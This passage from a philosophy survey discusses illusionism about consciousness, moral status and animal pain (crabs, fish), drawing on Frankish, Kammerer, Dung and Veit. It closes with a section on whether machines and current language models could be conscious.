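The first argument assumes that moral status can't have borderline cases, which is doubtful. Childhood has no exact end, but whether someone is a child affects what we owe them. The second argument doesn't need this assumption, so it is harder for a physicalist to avoid.

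As one alternative, Kammerer suggests that an animal's pain is bad because the animal wants it to stop. Scientists can study desires more easily than phenomenal states because we can define a desire by what it does. Desires vary greatly in sophistication. On some views even bacteria value parts of their surroundings in a very basic way, whereas people can want something to flourish and also want to keep caring about it. Kammerer therefore warns against using desire, like sentience, to divide creatures into those that matter and those that don't.

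### Crabs and other animals

Phenomenal realists hold that there either is or isn't something it is like to be a crab. They disagree about which things are conscious, some including only humans and others including every particle. Frankish argues that no experiment could decide between their theories, because experiments detect only physical states and behaviour. He adds that natural selection couldn't have made our sympathies sensitive to irreducibly subjective properties.

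If illusionists are right, there is no hidden inner fact about the crab. Biologists could investigate whether it guards an injured claw, gives up food to avoid an electric shock, or behaves differently for hours afterwards. Frankish suggests using such findings to place each species in a "consciousness space" with many dimensions. There might be no yes-or-no answer to whether the crab is conscious, but we could compare its reactions with ours in many ways. We would then ask how, rather than whether, we should care about the crab. Frankish concedes that this research wouldn't determine how to weigh a crab's suffering against a person's.

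A crab probably doesn't have the illusion of phenomenal consciousness, but on Frankish's view its pain still matters. He holds that pain is bad because of the reactions involved, and that the illusion is only a false belief about those reactions. Introspection can make a person's overall state worse, for example by causing worry about an illness, or improve it by offering sources of comfort.

It is less clear which reactions matter most. Kammerer quotes Luke Muehlhauser's description of spraining an ankle during a soccer game, not noticing for five seconds, and then feeling a rush of pain. Muehlhauser hoped nothing like the rush of pain happens to fish. If fish have only what happened in the first five seconds, he wasn't sure he cared. He offered this as an intuition, not his considered view, but the distinction is a useful one for researchers to look for.

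In *Does illusionism imply skepticism of animal consciousness?*, Dung (2022) argues that illusionism gives us no special reason to doubt animal consciousness, since if it is true, humans lack phenomenal consciousness too. Dung proposes asking instead which animals have the functional features that people mistake for phenomenal ones. In *Sentientism Still Under Threat*, Kammerer (2024) replies that his own doubts about sentience can be restated for these quasi-phenomenal features. Dung's question might then have no definite answer for some animals.

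In *Dennett, Nonhuman Animals, and Consciousness*, Rosenthal says that Dennett similarly relied on theory, holding that we should use our best theory of consciousness to decide whether other animals are conscious, and that the theory must first work for humans.

A recent exchange in the journal *Adaptive Behavior* shows how hard it can be to give up the idea of a felt quality. In a 2023 book, the philosopher Walter Veit traced consciousness to an ancient system that helped early animals choose what to do by evaluating things as good or bad. Frankish (2026), in *Closing the Cartesian bureau de change*, thinks this mostly fits his own approach, but objects that Veit sometimes writes as if animals first feel the value of something and then react to it. Veit writes in *What is consciousness?* that the objection concerns phrases such as "commanding sensations" and "imperative feelings". Frankish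 urges Veit to adopt a thoroughly functionalist account. Veit (2025), in *On the evolution, science and metaphysics of consciousness*, defends the book against Frankish and four other critics.

How we describe a crab's pain affects what we need to study. If a feeling makes the crab withdraw its claw, we need to find out whether the crab has that feeling as well as how it reacts. On Frankish's account, once we have fully described the reactions, there is nothing else to find.

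### Machines

Levy (2024) distinguishes phenomenal consciousness from two other kinds that a machine might have. A machine could be self-conscious if it processed some information as being about itself, and access conscious if it made the results of its processing available to many of its subsystems. Illusionists can accept that both of these kinds exist, but they deny that phenomenal consciousness does.

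Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, include illusionism among the positions they survey, but their framework for assessing AI consciousness doesn't require deciding whether it is true. They set aside what consciousness is and ask which features of a system's organisation go with which experiences. They exclude only views on which nobody could discover such a connection. In their illustrative assessments of current language models, the probability of consciousness ranges from below 0.01 to about 0.8. They warn that these figures show how much the result depends on the assumptions and aren't an established range. They also mention, without pursuing it, the possibility that there is no "fact of the matter".

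An illusionist would have difficulty interpreting these probabilities, because they could refer to phenomenal properties or to consciousness in a functional sense. The illusionist would put the probability of phenomenal properties at zero for both language models and humans. The probability of functional consciousness may depend on how much similarity to humans we require. Frankish would find the evidence used to calculate these probabilities more useful, such as which features of human organisation a model has or lacks.
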